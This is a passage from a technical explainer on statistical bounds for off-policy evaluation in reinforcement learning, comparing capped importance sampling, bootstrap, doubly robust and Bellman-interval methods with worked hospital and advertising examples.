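If returns are never negative, the missing part can't be negative either, so the estimate is too low on average. Suppose the new policy gives 10% of patients a dose that the doctors never give, and 80% of those patients would survive. The estimate will be 0.08 too low on average, as though they had all died. A lower bound on E[X] is therefore still a lower bound on V^π_e, but a looser one.

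This protection depends on the scale of the returns. Suppose the hospital scores survival as +100 and death as −100, as in the ventilation study described earlier. A missing trajectory contributes 0 to the sum, which is the average score when half the patients survive. If the unrecorded dose kills most patients, the estimate will be too high. The evaluator should therefore rescale the returns to between 0 and 1 before applying the weights.

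It also depends on dividing the total by the number of trajectories. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead, which usually makes the estimate less erratic. Thomas gives a counterexample in his dissertation. Two outcomes, with returns 0 and 1, are equally likely under π_e, but only the outcome with return 1 ever happens under π_b. Each record has a weight of 0.5, so ordinary importance sampling gives the correct answer, 0.5, while the variant gives 1.

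The weights provide a partial check. Their expected value is exactly 1 if the support condition holds and at most 1 if it fails. An average weight well below 1 therefore suggests that the records lack something π_e would often do, either because π_b never does it or because π_b does it so rarely that it hasn't happened yet.

### Ten decisions with two actions

The second problem can be severe even when the support condition holds. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions, each between two actions. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy chooses its preferred action with probability 0.9. Each preferred action in the records multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each other action multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

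| Preferred actions out of 10 | Weight | Share of trajectories under π_b | Share of trajectories under π_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 9 | 39.7 | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 6 or fewer | below 0.06 | 82.8% | 1.3% |

More than a third of patients would receive the preferred action all ten times under π_e, but only one in 1,024 did under π_b. If the hospital has 600 records, there is a 56% chance that none is from such a patient, and the estimate will then usually be about a third too low. If there is one and that patient survived, that patient alone adds 357/600, or about 0.6, to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased only because these large errors cancel out over many sets of records.

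With 600 direct trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence. The inequality also works for weighted returns, but they range from 0 to 357 instead of from 0 to 1. The half-width is proportional to the range, so the number of trajectories needed for the same half-width is proportional to the square of the range. The hospital would therefore need 357² times as many trajectories, or about 76 million.

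Most weights are far below 357, so this is much too cautious. The second moment of the weight, which is the average of its square, is a better measure of how widely the weighted returns are spread. For one decision it is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, and for ten decisions it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. Since returns are at most 1, the variance of the weighted return can't exceed 141.

The main term in Bernstein's inequality is

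√( 2 × variance × ln(1/δ) / n ).

For this term to be 0.05, the hospital would need at most about 340,000 trajectories. That is over 500 times the number of direct trials, but less than half a percent of 76 million. (Both the largest weight and the second moment grow exponentially with the horizon, so longer problems are much worse.)

### Capping the weighted returns

Bernstein's inequality requires the variance, which the hospital doesn't know. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance instead, but it also has a term proportional to the range. In the ten-decision example, this term is small enough that about 530,000 trajectories are enough in total. In longer problems, the range can be in the billions, which makes the bound useless for any realistic amount of data.

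Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, remove the range from the formula by capping. They choose a number c and replace every weighted return above c with c, so that Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower a number, so

E[Y] ≤ E[X] ≤ V^π_e.

Every Y lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with c as the range. Write Ȳ for the average of n independent capped returns and s² for their sample variance. For any c fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

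V^π_e ≥ Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The formula doesn't include the largest possible weighted return, so nobody has to compute it. The bound also holds when the support condition fails, because the proof requires only that E[X] ≤ V^π_e.

A smaller cap c raises the bound by shrinking the last two terms, but it also lowers the bound by shrinking the average. The table shows the typical lower bound at 95% confidence in the ten-decision example, assuming for simplicity that 80% of patients survive whatever the doctors do.

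| Cap c | Mean after capping | Lower bound, 10,000 trajectories | Lower bound, 1,000,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 357 (no effect) | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

With 10,000 trajectories, a cap of 40 doubles the lower bound, even though it lowers the mean by almost a third. With a million trajectories, the bound is higher without a cap. Hoeffding's inequality, applied without a cap, gives a lower bound of −3.6 for 10,000 trajectories and 0.36 for a million.

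The best cap therefore depends on the data, but the theorem requires a cap chosen independently of the records used to compute the bound. Trying many caps on the same records and keeping the highest bound would invalidate the 95% confidence level, just as choosing among many policies by their separate bounds does. Thomas and colleagues solve this by splitting the records.

1. Set aside a random 1/20 of the trajectories and compute their weighted returns.
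2. For each possible c, calculate the mean and variance of these returns after capping. Put them into the formula, with n equal to the number of trajectories in the other 19/20, to predict the bound.
3. Choose the c with the highest predicted bound, but never one below 1, since the true value can be as high as 1.
4. Apply the theorem with this c to the other 19/20.

A badly chosen cap lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. With few records, it is easy to choose badly. In the ten-decision example, 1/20 of the 10,000 trajectories is 500, and there is a 61% chance that none of them has the largest weight. Thomas and colleagues call their way of choosing c ad hoc, and Thomas's dissertation sets aside 1/5 of the data instead of 1/20. This increases the half-width by about 12%, compared with less than 3% for 1/20.

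Thomas acknowledges that Bottou and colleagues independently published a similar method in 2013. They set the largest weights to zero instead of reducing them to c, which discards more of the value. Their threshold was the fifth-largest weight in the same data used to compute the bound, so their confidence level is only approximate. In Thomas's gridworld tests, their bounds were looser than the capped ones, even though their guarantee was weaker.

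### Why capping works only for lower bounds

Capping lowers the mean by an unknown amount, so an upper bound on the capped mean may be below the true value. With a cap of 40 in the example above, the capped mean is 0.55. Given enough data, an upper bound on it would be close to 0.55, which is below the policy's value of 0.80.

Thomas recommends computing an upper bound by reversing the returns before applying the weights. The hospital would score each death as 1 and each survival as 0, then compute a capped lower bound on the death rate. A lower bound of 15% on the death rate under π_e gives an upper bound of 85% on the survival rate.

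The uncapped inequality gives both lower and upper bounds, and it is practical when there is only one decision, because the weight is then a single ratio. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use it for tasks such as ranking search results. The largest possible weighted return is the maximum reward divided by the lowest probability with which the logging policy chooses any action. If that probability is 0.01 and rewards are at most 1, the range is 100. Their algorithm learns a new ranking policy from the logs and deploys it once the new policy's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound for the policy in use.

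Zitouni and colleagues use the same one-sided argument to justify clipping large weights in their bounds for neural-network policies. They note that clipping makes a bound more conservative but leaves it valid.

The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues doesn't use doubly robust corrections, which combine importance weights with a learned model to reduce variance, although Steier's survey credits them with doing so. Later in 2015, Jiang and Li extended the technique to sequential decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls the capped bound the state of the art at the time and proposes approximate bounds that combine learned models with bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data).

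### The mountain car test

Thomas and colleagues first tested the capped bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill in front of it, so the car must first reverse up the hill behind it to gain speed. Each episode had at most 20 steps. The behaviour policy was poor, and the evaluation policy was a modified version of it that should have been better. The researchers computed 95% lower bounds from 100,000 trajectories.

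| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without a cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The average weighted return was 0.191. A value can't be negative, so the last two bounds are worthless.

The two negative bounds are so low because the range of possible weighted returns is so large. At any one step, the evaluation policy was at most about 2.9 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take the recorded action. If that ratio occurred at all 20 steps, the weight would be over a billion. (The paper gives the maximum as 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, but both negative bounds correspond to a maximum of about 1.5 billion.) The largest weighted return among the 100,000 trajectories was only 316, and the best cap was around 100.

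Anderson's inequality did better because it depends on the largest return observed, not the largest possible. However, it uses the whole distribution of the observed returns, which tends to make it loose when large values are not a problem. It also requires all trajectories to come from the same behaviour policy, whereas the capped bound lets an organisation combine records from every policy it has used.

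The capped bound is 0.037 below the sample mean. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same gap with about 1,100 direct trials, so by this measure each direct trial was as informative as about 90 logged trajectories. Using the logs is still a good choice if they already exist and a direct trial could do harm.

### The advertising test

The second test was closer to commercial use. Thomas and colleagues worked with Adobe, whose software chooses advertisements for other companies' websites. They used a simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with several hundred thousand visitors a day. The simulator described each visitor with 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor. The return was the number of clicks.

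Clicks are rare, so most trajectories had a return of zero. The behaviour policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and a new policy from a reinforcement learning algorithm averaged about 0.086, 12% more. Thomas and colleagues measured these values by running each policy a million times in the simulator. An evaluator with only the behaviour policy's logs would have had the following 95% bounds on the new policy's value.

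| Logged trajectories | Lower bound on clicks per visitor | Certified improvement over 0.0765 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million | 0.0803 | 5% |

Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22, even with 20 million trajectories. Thomas and colleagues considered the first result too small an improvement to justify changing policies, so they collected another 3 million trajectories.

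A website of this size gets two million visitors within a couple of weeks. If clicks are nearly independent, a direct trial using the empirical Bernstein inequality would have needed only about 33,000 visitors under the new policy to show that it was better. Using logged data takes more visitors, but nobody is shown the new policy until there is evidence for it.

They then ran the new policy in the simulator for a million trajectories and computed a third bound from all 6 million. The paper gives this bound as 0.81, evidently a typo for 0.081, since the policy's true value is 0.086.

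By this point the old logs were probably making the bound worse. Trajectories from the evaluation policy have a weight of 1, so the million new ones were direct trials of that policy. On the same assumption about clicks, the empirical Bernstein inequality would give a bound of about 0.085 from those trials alone. Thomas and colleagues averaged them with 5 million much noisier weighted returns, using one cap for all of them. The general version of their theorem allows a different cap for each trajectory and gives more influence to those with lower caps, so they could have used it to favour the direct trials.

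The three bounds also don't hold jointly at 95% confidence. The union bound requires a failure probability of δ/3 for each, which would have made the statistical terms in the formula at least 14% larger. That would probably have pushed the first bound below 0.0765, but not the second.

Thomas's dissertation describes a later test that needed much less data. It used a different company's website, with 10 decisions per visitor instead of 20, and a variant of importance sampling that weights each reward using only the actions taken before it. The behaviour policy earned clicks on 0.432% of visits. The capped method used 100,000 trajectories, a tenth of them from a policy that chose at random, and gave a lower bound of 0.447% for a new policy whose true rate was 0.496%.

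Thomas also repeated tests 100 times in a gridworld, mountain car and the advertising simulator to check how often the bounds were wrong. The capped bound almost never exceeded the true value, which suggests that it could be considerably tighter without exceeding its allowed error rate.

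## Which methods give tighter bounds, and what do they assume?

An evaluator can get a tighter bound than the capped bound by accepting an error rate that is only approximately δ or by using an estimate that varies less than the weighted returns, and many methods do both.

### Exact and approximate bounds

A lower bound is exact if, whenever its assumptions hold, it exceeds the true value with probability at most δ at every sample size. The capped bound is exact. An approximate bound's error rate only approaches δ as the number of trajectories grows, and there is usually no way to tell how many are enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm "safe" if it relies on exact bounds and "semi-safe" if it relies on approximate ones.

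The simplest approximate bound comes from Student's t-test:

V^π_e ≥ X̄ − t × s/√n.

Here X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of n weighted returns, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large n. The formula treats X̄ as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large enough samples. The capped bound multiplies s/√n by 2.72 and has another term for the cap. Even without that term, the t-test needs only a little over a third as much data for the same margin of error and the same s.

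The bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with one that it builds from the sample.

1. Draw n weighted returns at random from the n in the sample, with replacement, and average them.
2. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
3. Take an average near the bottom of the list as the lower bound. For 95% confidence, a plain bootstrap takes the 100th lowest. The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap moves up or down the list to allow for skewness in the sample.

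Thomas and colleagues compared the three bounds on a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers and counted, over 100,000 trials, how often a 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean. The capped bound never did. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% for small samples and rose towards 5% for large ones. BCa's error rate was about 5%, the most a 95% bound allows, at every sample size.

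The t-test is conservative here because a sample whose average is too high usually contains a few very large values. These also increase the sample standard deviation s, which lowers the bound.

This was an easy test, though, because the gamma distribution has a skewness of 1.4, while the weighted returns in the ten-decision example of the last section have a skewness of about 30. A long lower tail is more dangerous. If a policy saves 99.9% of patients and a hospital runs it on 600 patients, there is a 55% chance that nobody dies. In that case s is zero, every resample has an average of 1, and both the t-test and the bootstrap give a lower bound of 1. Their error rate is therefore at least 55% instead of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 0.95.

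Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by arguing that the other assumptions are often worse. For example, treating X̄ as normal may be a smaller mistake than assuming that a website's visitors stay the same from month to month. They also point out that medical researchers routinely use BCa. These are fair points, but an error from one false assumption adds to the errors from the others. Still, according to *Bootstrapping with Models*, bootstrapping the weighted returns needs only about a tenth as much data as concentration inequalities such as the capped bound.

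### Weighted importance sampling

Importance weights have an expected value of 1, but in any particular set of records their average is usually different. Weighted importance sampling corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

V̂ = (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

In the last section's example with a high and a low dose, suppose the new policy's true value is 0.75 and, by chance, 110 of 1,000 patients received the high dose instead of the expected 100. Of those 110, 88 survived, as did 623 of the other 890. Ordinary importance sampling overestimates the value at 0.786 because each of the ten extra high-dose patients counts five times. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1,044, instead of by the number of patients gives 0.753.

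The result is always a weighted average of observed returns, so one enormous weight can't push it above 1. The evaluator can also apply the correction separately at each step, multiplying each reward by the product of the ratios up to that step and dividing by the average of those products. Jiang and Li call this the most practical estimator in the importance sampling family.

Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's return, which has expected value V^π_b. As trajectories accumulate, the estimate moves from V^π_b to V^π_e. If the doctors' policy, π_b, is the better one, the estimate is too high on average until then. Hanna, Stone and Niekum argue in *Bootstrapping with Models* that this is harmless when testing whether the new policy beats the old one, since the bias pulls the estimate towards V^π_b but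 not past it. The bias is a problem if the new policy has to meet a fixed standard that the old one already exceeds.

The terms also share a denominator, so they aren't independent, and neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the capped bound applies directly. Evaluators generally bootstrap this estimate instead.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. For one decision, the estimate from each record is

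V̂(s) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a)),

where ρ = π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s), R̂ is the predicted reward, and V̂(s) is the average prediction over the actions π_e might take. Jiang and Li extended this to sequences. Start with D_(H+1) = 0 and work backwards from the last step:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + D_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)).

Q̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following π_e. D₁ is the trajectory's estimate. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to ordinary per-step importance sampling.

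The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Averaged over the behaviour policy's actions, ρ_t × Q̂(s_t, a_t) equals V̂(s_t), so whatever the model adds in one place it subtracts in the other. This requires fitting Q̂ on separate data. (The name refers to cases where π_b is unknown and the evaluator estimates both the ratios and the model. In large samples, the answer is then correct if either is.)

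A good model removes only part of the variance. Jiang and Li's variance formula has one term for the randomness in the behaviour policy's actions, and others for the randomness of rewards and next states. An accurate Q̂ almost removes the first term but leaves the others. In the ten-decision example, 80% of patients survive whatever the dose, so a perfect model predicts 0.8 everywhere and D₁ = 0.8 + w(G − 0.8). The variance is about 22, compared with 112 for ordinary importance sampling, so the hospital needs about a fifth as many records. The variance is still 141 times that of a direct trial, because each patient's survival remains random and the weights magnify that randomness.

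D₁ is an average of independent terms across trajectories, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an exact bound. But D₁'s range still depends on the largest product of ratios, and Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations in practice. Capping doesn't solve this because it requires weighted returns that are never negative, and in the example, a patient who received the preferred dose ten times and died has a D₁ of −285.

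### Ratios of visit frequencies

All of these estimates multiply one ratio for every step, and researchers call the resulting exponential growth in variance the curse of horizon. The product is the right weight for a whole history, but if the Markov property holds, a reward depends only on the state and action that produced it. It is then enough to know how much more often π_e would reach that state and take that action:

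weight = (d_e(s) / d_b(s)) × (π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)),

where d_e(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s.

In the ten-decision example, suppose that a patient's condition depends only on the previous dose. The visit ratio and the action ratio are then each at most 1.8, so the weight is at most 3.24, whether there are ten decisions or a thousand. The product of ratios can reach 357 after ten decisions. If the state had to include every earlier dose, the visit ratio would equal the product of the earlier ratios, and the weight would again be the full product.

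Nobody knows how often π_e would reach each state, but its visits to a state must equal its starts there plus its arrivals from elsewhere. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition for discounted problems in terms of the unknown ratio w(s) = d_e(s)/d_b(s):

w(s′) d_b(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ d_b(s, a, s′) × (π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)) × w(s).

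The sum is over all s and a, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and d_b(s, a, s′) is how often the transition occurs under π_b. The evaluator estimates d_b from the records. With a finite list of states, this is one linear equation per state. With too many states to list, the evaluator has to choose a class of functions for w, and the estimate is biased if the class doesn't contain the correct w.

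The recorded frequencies are uncertain, so Wang, Gao and Zha consider every distribution of actions and next states within a set distance of the recorded one, and report the smallest and largest values that result. With a suitable distance, this interval has a guarantee at finite sample sizes. They assume that there are finitely many states and that both policies keep returning to all of them.

### Learned models and the bootstrap

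One can also drop the weights, learn a model of the environment from the records, and run π_e in it. Hanna, Stone and Niekum combine this approach with the bootstrap.

1. Draw n trajectories from the records, with replacement.
2. Fit a model of the transitions to them.
3. Simulate π_e in the model and record its average return.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the 100th lowest average.

This method doesn't require knowing the behavior policy π_b, so it suits hospital records. It also works when the evaluation policy π_e is deterministic. Importance weights do badly in that case because a single recorded action that differs from π_e's choice reduces a trajectory's weight to zero.

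The danger is model bias. If the true transitions are outside the class of models, every resample gives a model with much the same error. The 2,000 averages may then cluster tightly around a wrong value, and more data will not correct this. Hanna, Stone and Niekum derive an upper limit on the bias, but it is proportional to the largest possible return, and they found it too loose to subtract from the bound.

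They tested this method and a version of doubly robust estimation that uses weighted importance sampling. In mountain car, both gave tighter bounds than bootstrapped importance sampling as data accumulated, with error rates well below 5%. With only two trajectories, any of the methods could have an error rate above 5%. In a second task, where a moving point had to avoid cliffs, they deliberately used the wrong class of models. The model-based bound settled below the best achievable one, which was harmless, but a different wrong model could have made it too high. The wrong model also hurt the doubly robust version, which did worse than weighted importance sampling alone until it had more data.

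They recommend using the model if it predicts held-out data well, with its errors weighted towards the states and actions that π_e would reach. If the model's quality is unknown, they prefer the doubly robust version. For a strict guarantee, they recommend an exact bound.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit the model once, use it to simulate new sets of records under the behaviour policy π_b, and evaluate π_e from each set. The spread of these estimates around the original one shows how large the error is likely to be. Fitting the model requires only single transitions, so the records can include fragments of trajectories. The method assumes finitely many states and a fixed horizon. Its intervals reach the stated coverage only as the number of trajectories grows, and only if π_b sometimes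 takes every action π_e would take in every state π_e would reach.

The table compares how often two-sided 95% intervals contained the true value under the paper's method and under the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples whole trajectories. Each entry is based on 100 repetitions. One task had two states and ten steps, and the other was a grid with a cliff.

| Task | Trajectories | Ordinary bootstrap: coverage, average width | New method: coverage, average width |
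|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 50 | 91%, 2.98 | 89%, 2.13 |
| Two states | 1,000 | 95%, 0.39 | 95%, 0.39 |
| Cliff | 50 | 93%, 944 | 72%, 687 |
| Cliff | 100 | 99%, 67 | 86%, 96 |
| Cliff | 200 | 94%, 5.6 | 88%, 5.6 |
| Cliff | 1,000 | 94%, 2.5 | 94%, 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms the ordinary bootstrap for small off-policy samples. This conclusion is defensible for the two-state task, where their method's intervals are narrower and the difference in coverage could be due to chance. On the cliff task, their method's coverage is clearly too low with 200 trajectories or fewer, and with 100 its intervals are also wider on average than the bootstrap's. A likely reason is that the model gives zero probability to any transition missing from the records, so the simulated records never contain it.

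### Every value function that fits the data

Another family of methods avoids both importance weights and a model of the transitions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π_e afterwards. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation: on average, Q(s, a) equals the reward plus γ times the value of Q at the next state, with the next action chosen by π_e. So the evaluator can

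1. choose a class of candidate functions,
2. keep every candidate whose mismatch with the Bellman equation is small enough to be luck, and
3. report the smallest and largest policy value among those that remain.

In an environment with one state, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, suppose the average recorded reward is 0.70. A candidate value q then has an average mismatch of 0.70 + 0.9q − q, or 0.70 − 0.1q. If sampling error could produce a mismatch of up to 0.01 in either direction, the interval for q is 6.9 to 7.1.

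With many states, an evaluator can't just average the squared mismatches. Even the true function has a mismatch on individual transitions, because the next state is random, and squaring stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, multiply the mismatches of pairs of transitions instead:

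L(Q) = (1/n²) Σ e_i × K(x_i, x_j) × e_j, summed over all i and j.

Here e_i is the mismatch on transition i, and the kernel K measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The randomness in one transition is unrelated to the randomness in another, so these products average to nearly zero for the true function. A wrong function tends to have mismatches of the same sign in similar states, which makes L(Q) large.

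Feng and colleagues keep every candidate Q with L(Q) below a threshold λ. The result is exact if the class contains the true Q-function. The threshold only has to be high enough to keep that one function, so the evaluator doesn't need a union bound over the class. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the behavior policy π_b.

However, the threshold can be very conservative. With γ = 0.9, a kernel of at most 1 and 10,000 transitions, their general inequality gives a λ of about 15. In the one-state example, every q between 0 and 10 has a squared mismatch of at most 0.49, so this threshold excludes none of them. Wang, Gao and Zha also note that the width shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

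CoinDICE, from Dai and colleagues (2020), represents uncertainty through the data instead of a threshold. As Wang, Gao and Zha describe it, the method reweights the recorded transitions, keeping the weights close to equal, and finds the lowest and highest policy values that result. It assumes that the transitions are independent, or nearly so. The optimisation may not be guaranteed to reach the true extremes, in which case the interval could be too narrow.

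Jiang and Huang's minimax value intervals (2020) use a class of value functions and a class of weight functions, and only one of the two classes has to contain the true function. The intervals reflect how much the estimate depends on the choice of classes. They aren't confidence intervals in the usual sense because, as Feng and colleagues point out, they don't account for randomness in the data.

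A Bellman interval loses its guarantee if the true function is outside the chosen class. Suppose 90% of mildly ill patients would survive a high dose, but only 50% of severely ill patients would, and doctors have given the dose almost only to the mildly ill. If half of all patients are severely ill, a new policy that gives everyone the dose has a value of 0.70. But if every function in the class ignores severity, the ones that fit the records give a value near 0.90. With enough severely ill patients in the records, no function in the class will fit, and the evaluator can tell from the empty set that the class is wrong. Until then, the interval is narrow but excludes the true value. A richer class is less likely to exclude the true function, but it usually gives a wider interval.

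### Matching weights step by step

*Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) combines weights with a class of value functions. It applies to fixed-horizon problems and gives each recorded trajectory a separate weight at each step.

1. Start with every weight equal to 1.
2. At step h, compute the average of each function f in the class over the recorded states, using the previous step's weights and the actions π_e would take.
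3. Choose new weights so that the weighted average of f over the recorded states and actions matches this, as nearly as possible, for every f at once. The largest remaining difference is the matching loss.
4. After the last step, estimate the policy's value by adding up the weighted average rewards.

If the class contains the true Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

(sum of the matching losses) + V_max × √( 2 ln(2(H+1)/δ) / n ) × (sum of the weights' sizes).

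V_max is the largest possible return, and the size of a step's weights is their root mean square. The evaluator can compute the whole formula from the data without knowing π_b. The formula has no term for the number of functions in the class. The proof assumes that the trajectories are independent and that the weights are chosen without looking at what happened after each step.

Q-MMR's advantage over importance sampling appears at longer horizons. If a patient's condition in the ten-decision example depends only on the previous dose and the matching loss is zero, Q-MMR's formula requires about 1.4 million trajectories for an error of at most 0.05 in either direction. Importance sampling requires about 330,000, by the main term of Bernstein's inequality. With 20 decisions, Q-MMR needs 6 million and importance sampling needs 47 million.

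The weights can grow large. Li and Jiang construct an example in which choosing the smallest possible weights at the first step makes the average squared weight grow to about 72,000 by step ten, while larger first-step weights would have allowed every later weight to be 1. Bellman completeness rules out this growth, but it is a much stronger assumption. Without it, the formula is still valid, and the evaluator will see when the bound has become useless.

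If the true Q is outside the function class, the error has an extra term that depends on how far Q is from the nearest function in the class. Nobody can compute that term, because Q is unknown.

Li and Jiang prove their guarantee but don't report measured coverage rates. Q-MMR can still be compared with the bootstrap, because it gives the same estimate that Wang, Li and colleagues bootstrap when the states are few and the records contain every state-action pair. In their two-state task with 1,000 trajectories, the bootstrap interval was 0.39 wide and contained the true value 95% of the time. Q-MMR's exact bound would extend at least 12 on either side of the estimate. Returns in this task lie between 0 and 10, so the bound wouldn't rule out any possible value. Li and Jiang note that a variance-based inequality would be easy to substitute, and this would narrow the gap between the two intervals.

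### The methods side by side

| Method | What the evaluator must know | Main assumption | Exact or approximate | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bound | π_b | Independent trajectories, returns never negative | Exact | Weights can grow exponentially |
| Student's t or BCa on weighted returns | π_b | Sample large enough to represent the upper and lower tails | Approximate | Weights can grow exponentially |
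| Weighted importance sampling with bootstrap | π_b | Small-sample bias is negligible | Approximate | Weights can grow exponentially, but the estimate stays in range |
| Doubly robust estimation | π_b and a model fitted on separate data | Model accurate enough to reduce variance | Exact with Hoeffding, usually approximate | Exponential growth remains if outcomes are random |
| Visit-frequency ratios with a robust interval | π_b, or a good estimate of it | Markov property, finite states that both policies revisit | Both versions exist | No product over steps |
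| Learned model with bootstrap | Nothing about π_b | Class of models contains the true transitions | Approximate | Model errors accumulate |
| Bootstrap from simulated records | π_b, or an estimate of it | Finite states, π_b covers what π_e would do | Approximate | No product over steps, but each step needs its own data |
| Kernel Bellman interval | Nothing about π_b | Class contains the true Q | Exact | Threshold grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ) |
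| CoinDICE | Nothing about π_b | Nearly independent transitions, adequate function classes | Both versions exist | No product over steps |
| Minimax value interval | Nothing about π_b | One of two classes contains the truth | Neither, since it ignores sampling error | No product over steps |
| Q-MMR | Nothing about π_b | Class contains the true Q, independent trajectories | Exact | Errors add up over steps, and weights can grow exponentially without completeness |

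## When can no method give a useful bound?

Some records contain so little information about what the evaluation policy would do that no method can use them to give a useful bound. The proof compares environments that no method can tell apart using the records.

### Two environments with the same records

Suppose doctors have never given dose C, and a new policy would give it to every patient. Imagine two hospitals that are identical except that everyone given C would survive in one and die in the other. Both generate the same records with the same probabilities, because nobody in the records received C. Any method will therefore return any given bound equally often in both hospitals.

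The policy's value is 0 in the hospital where C is fatal, so a valid 95% lower bound must be 0 or less at least 95% of the time there. It must then be 0 or less just as often in the other hospital, where the policy's value is 1. Since a value can't be negative, the bound is useless.

If the new policy gives C to only 10% of patients, the argument applies to that 10%. If 80% of the other patients survive, the policy's value is between 0.72 and 0.82, and more records of the same kind will never narrow that range. Narrowing it requires an assumption, such as that survival changes smoothly with the dose.

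An action that is merely rare causes a milder version of this problem. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove a lower bound for problems with one decision. They assume that there are finitely many actions, that the evaluator knows both policies, and that each action's average reward lies in a known range, here 0 to 1. For any estimator and any set of actions B, there is an environment in which the mean squared error is at least

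¼ × π_e(B)² × P(none of the n records contains an action from B).

If doctors gave a dose to one patient in 1,000, a set of 600 records has a 55% chance of containing no such patient. For a policy that always gives this dose, any estimator therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.37 in some environment. By comparison, always answering 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

Once every action has appeared many times, the main limit is random variation in the rewards. Li and colleagues show that the mean squared error can't then be much below V₁/n in the worst case, where

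V₁ = Σ π_e(a)² × (variance of a's reward) / π_b(a), summed over all actions a.

Importance sampling doesn't reach this limit. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients and two doses, its standard error is 0.040, whereas √(V₁/n) is 0.021. A simpler estimator averages the survival rates of the two doses in the proportions that π_e would use, and its standard error is very close to 0.021. No estimator can do better in the worst case as n grows.

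### The coverage coefficient

With many states, the evaluator has to consider how often each policy reaches a state as well as what it does there. The coverage coefficient combines the two:

C = the largest value of d_e(s, a) / d_b(s, a) over all states s and actions a,

where d_e(s, a) and d_b(s, a) are the shares of time that the evaluation policy and the data spend on that state-action pair. C is 1 if the data come from π_e itself, and it is infinite if π_e would ever do something that the data can't contain. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an error bound proportional to √(C/n) for a standard method of estimating Q-functions, so doubling C doubles the data required. Their bound assumes Bellman completeness.

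A large C isn't always a serious problem. Suppose π_e gives a certain dose to 1% of patients and the doctors gave it to one in 100,000. C is 1,000, but those patients can change the policy's value by at most 0.01. The average squared ratio, which never exceeds C, is only about 11 here and is a better guide to the difficulty.

### How the horizon multiplies small differences

Importance sampling needs the data to cover whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering states and actions. In the ten-decision example, where π_e takes its preferred action with probability 0.9 and π_b with probability 0.5, the second moment of the weight is 1.64^H for H decisions. The table shows this growth for π_e and for policies closer to π_b.

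| Probability of the preferred action under π_e | Second moment, 10 decisions | Second moment, 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.004 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 1,670 |
| 0.9 | 141 | 5.5 × 10^10 |

For the last policy and 50 decisions, a half-width of 0.05 requires on the order of 100 trillion trajectories, based on the main term of Bernstein's inequality. But importance sampling works well for a small change to a policy, even over a long horizon H. Jiang and Xie note that the weights stay bounded if no single ratio exceeds 1 by more than a constant divided by H.

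### When the Markov property helps

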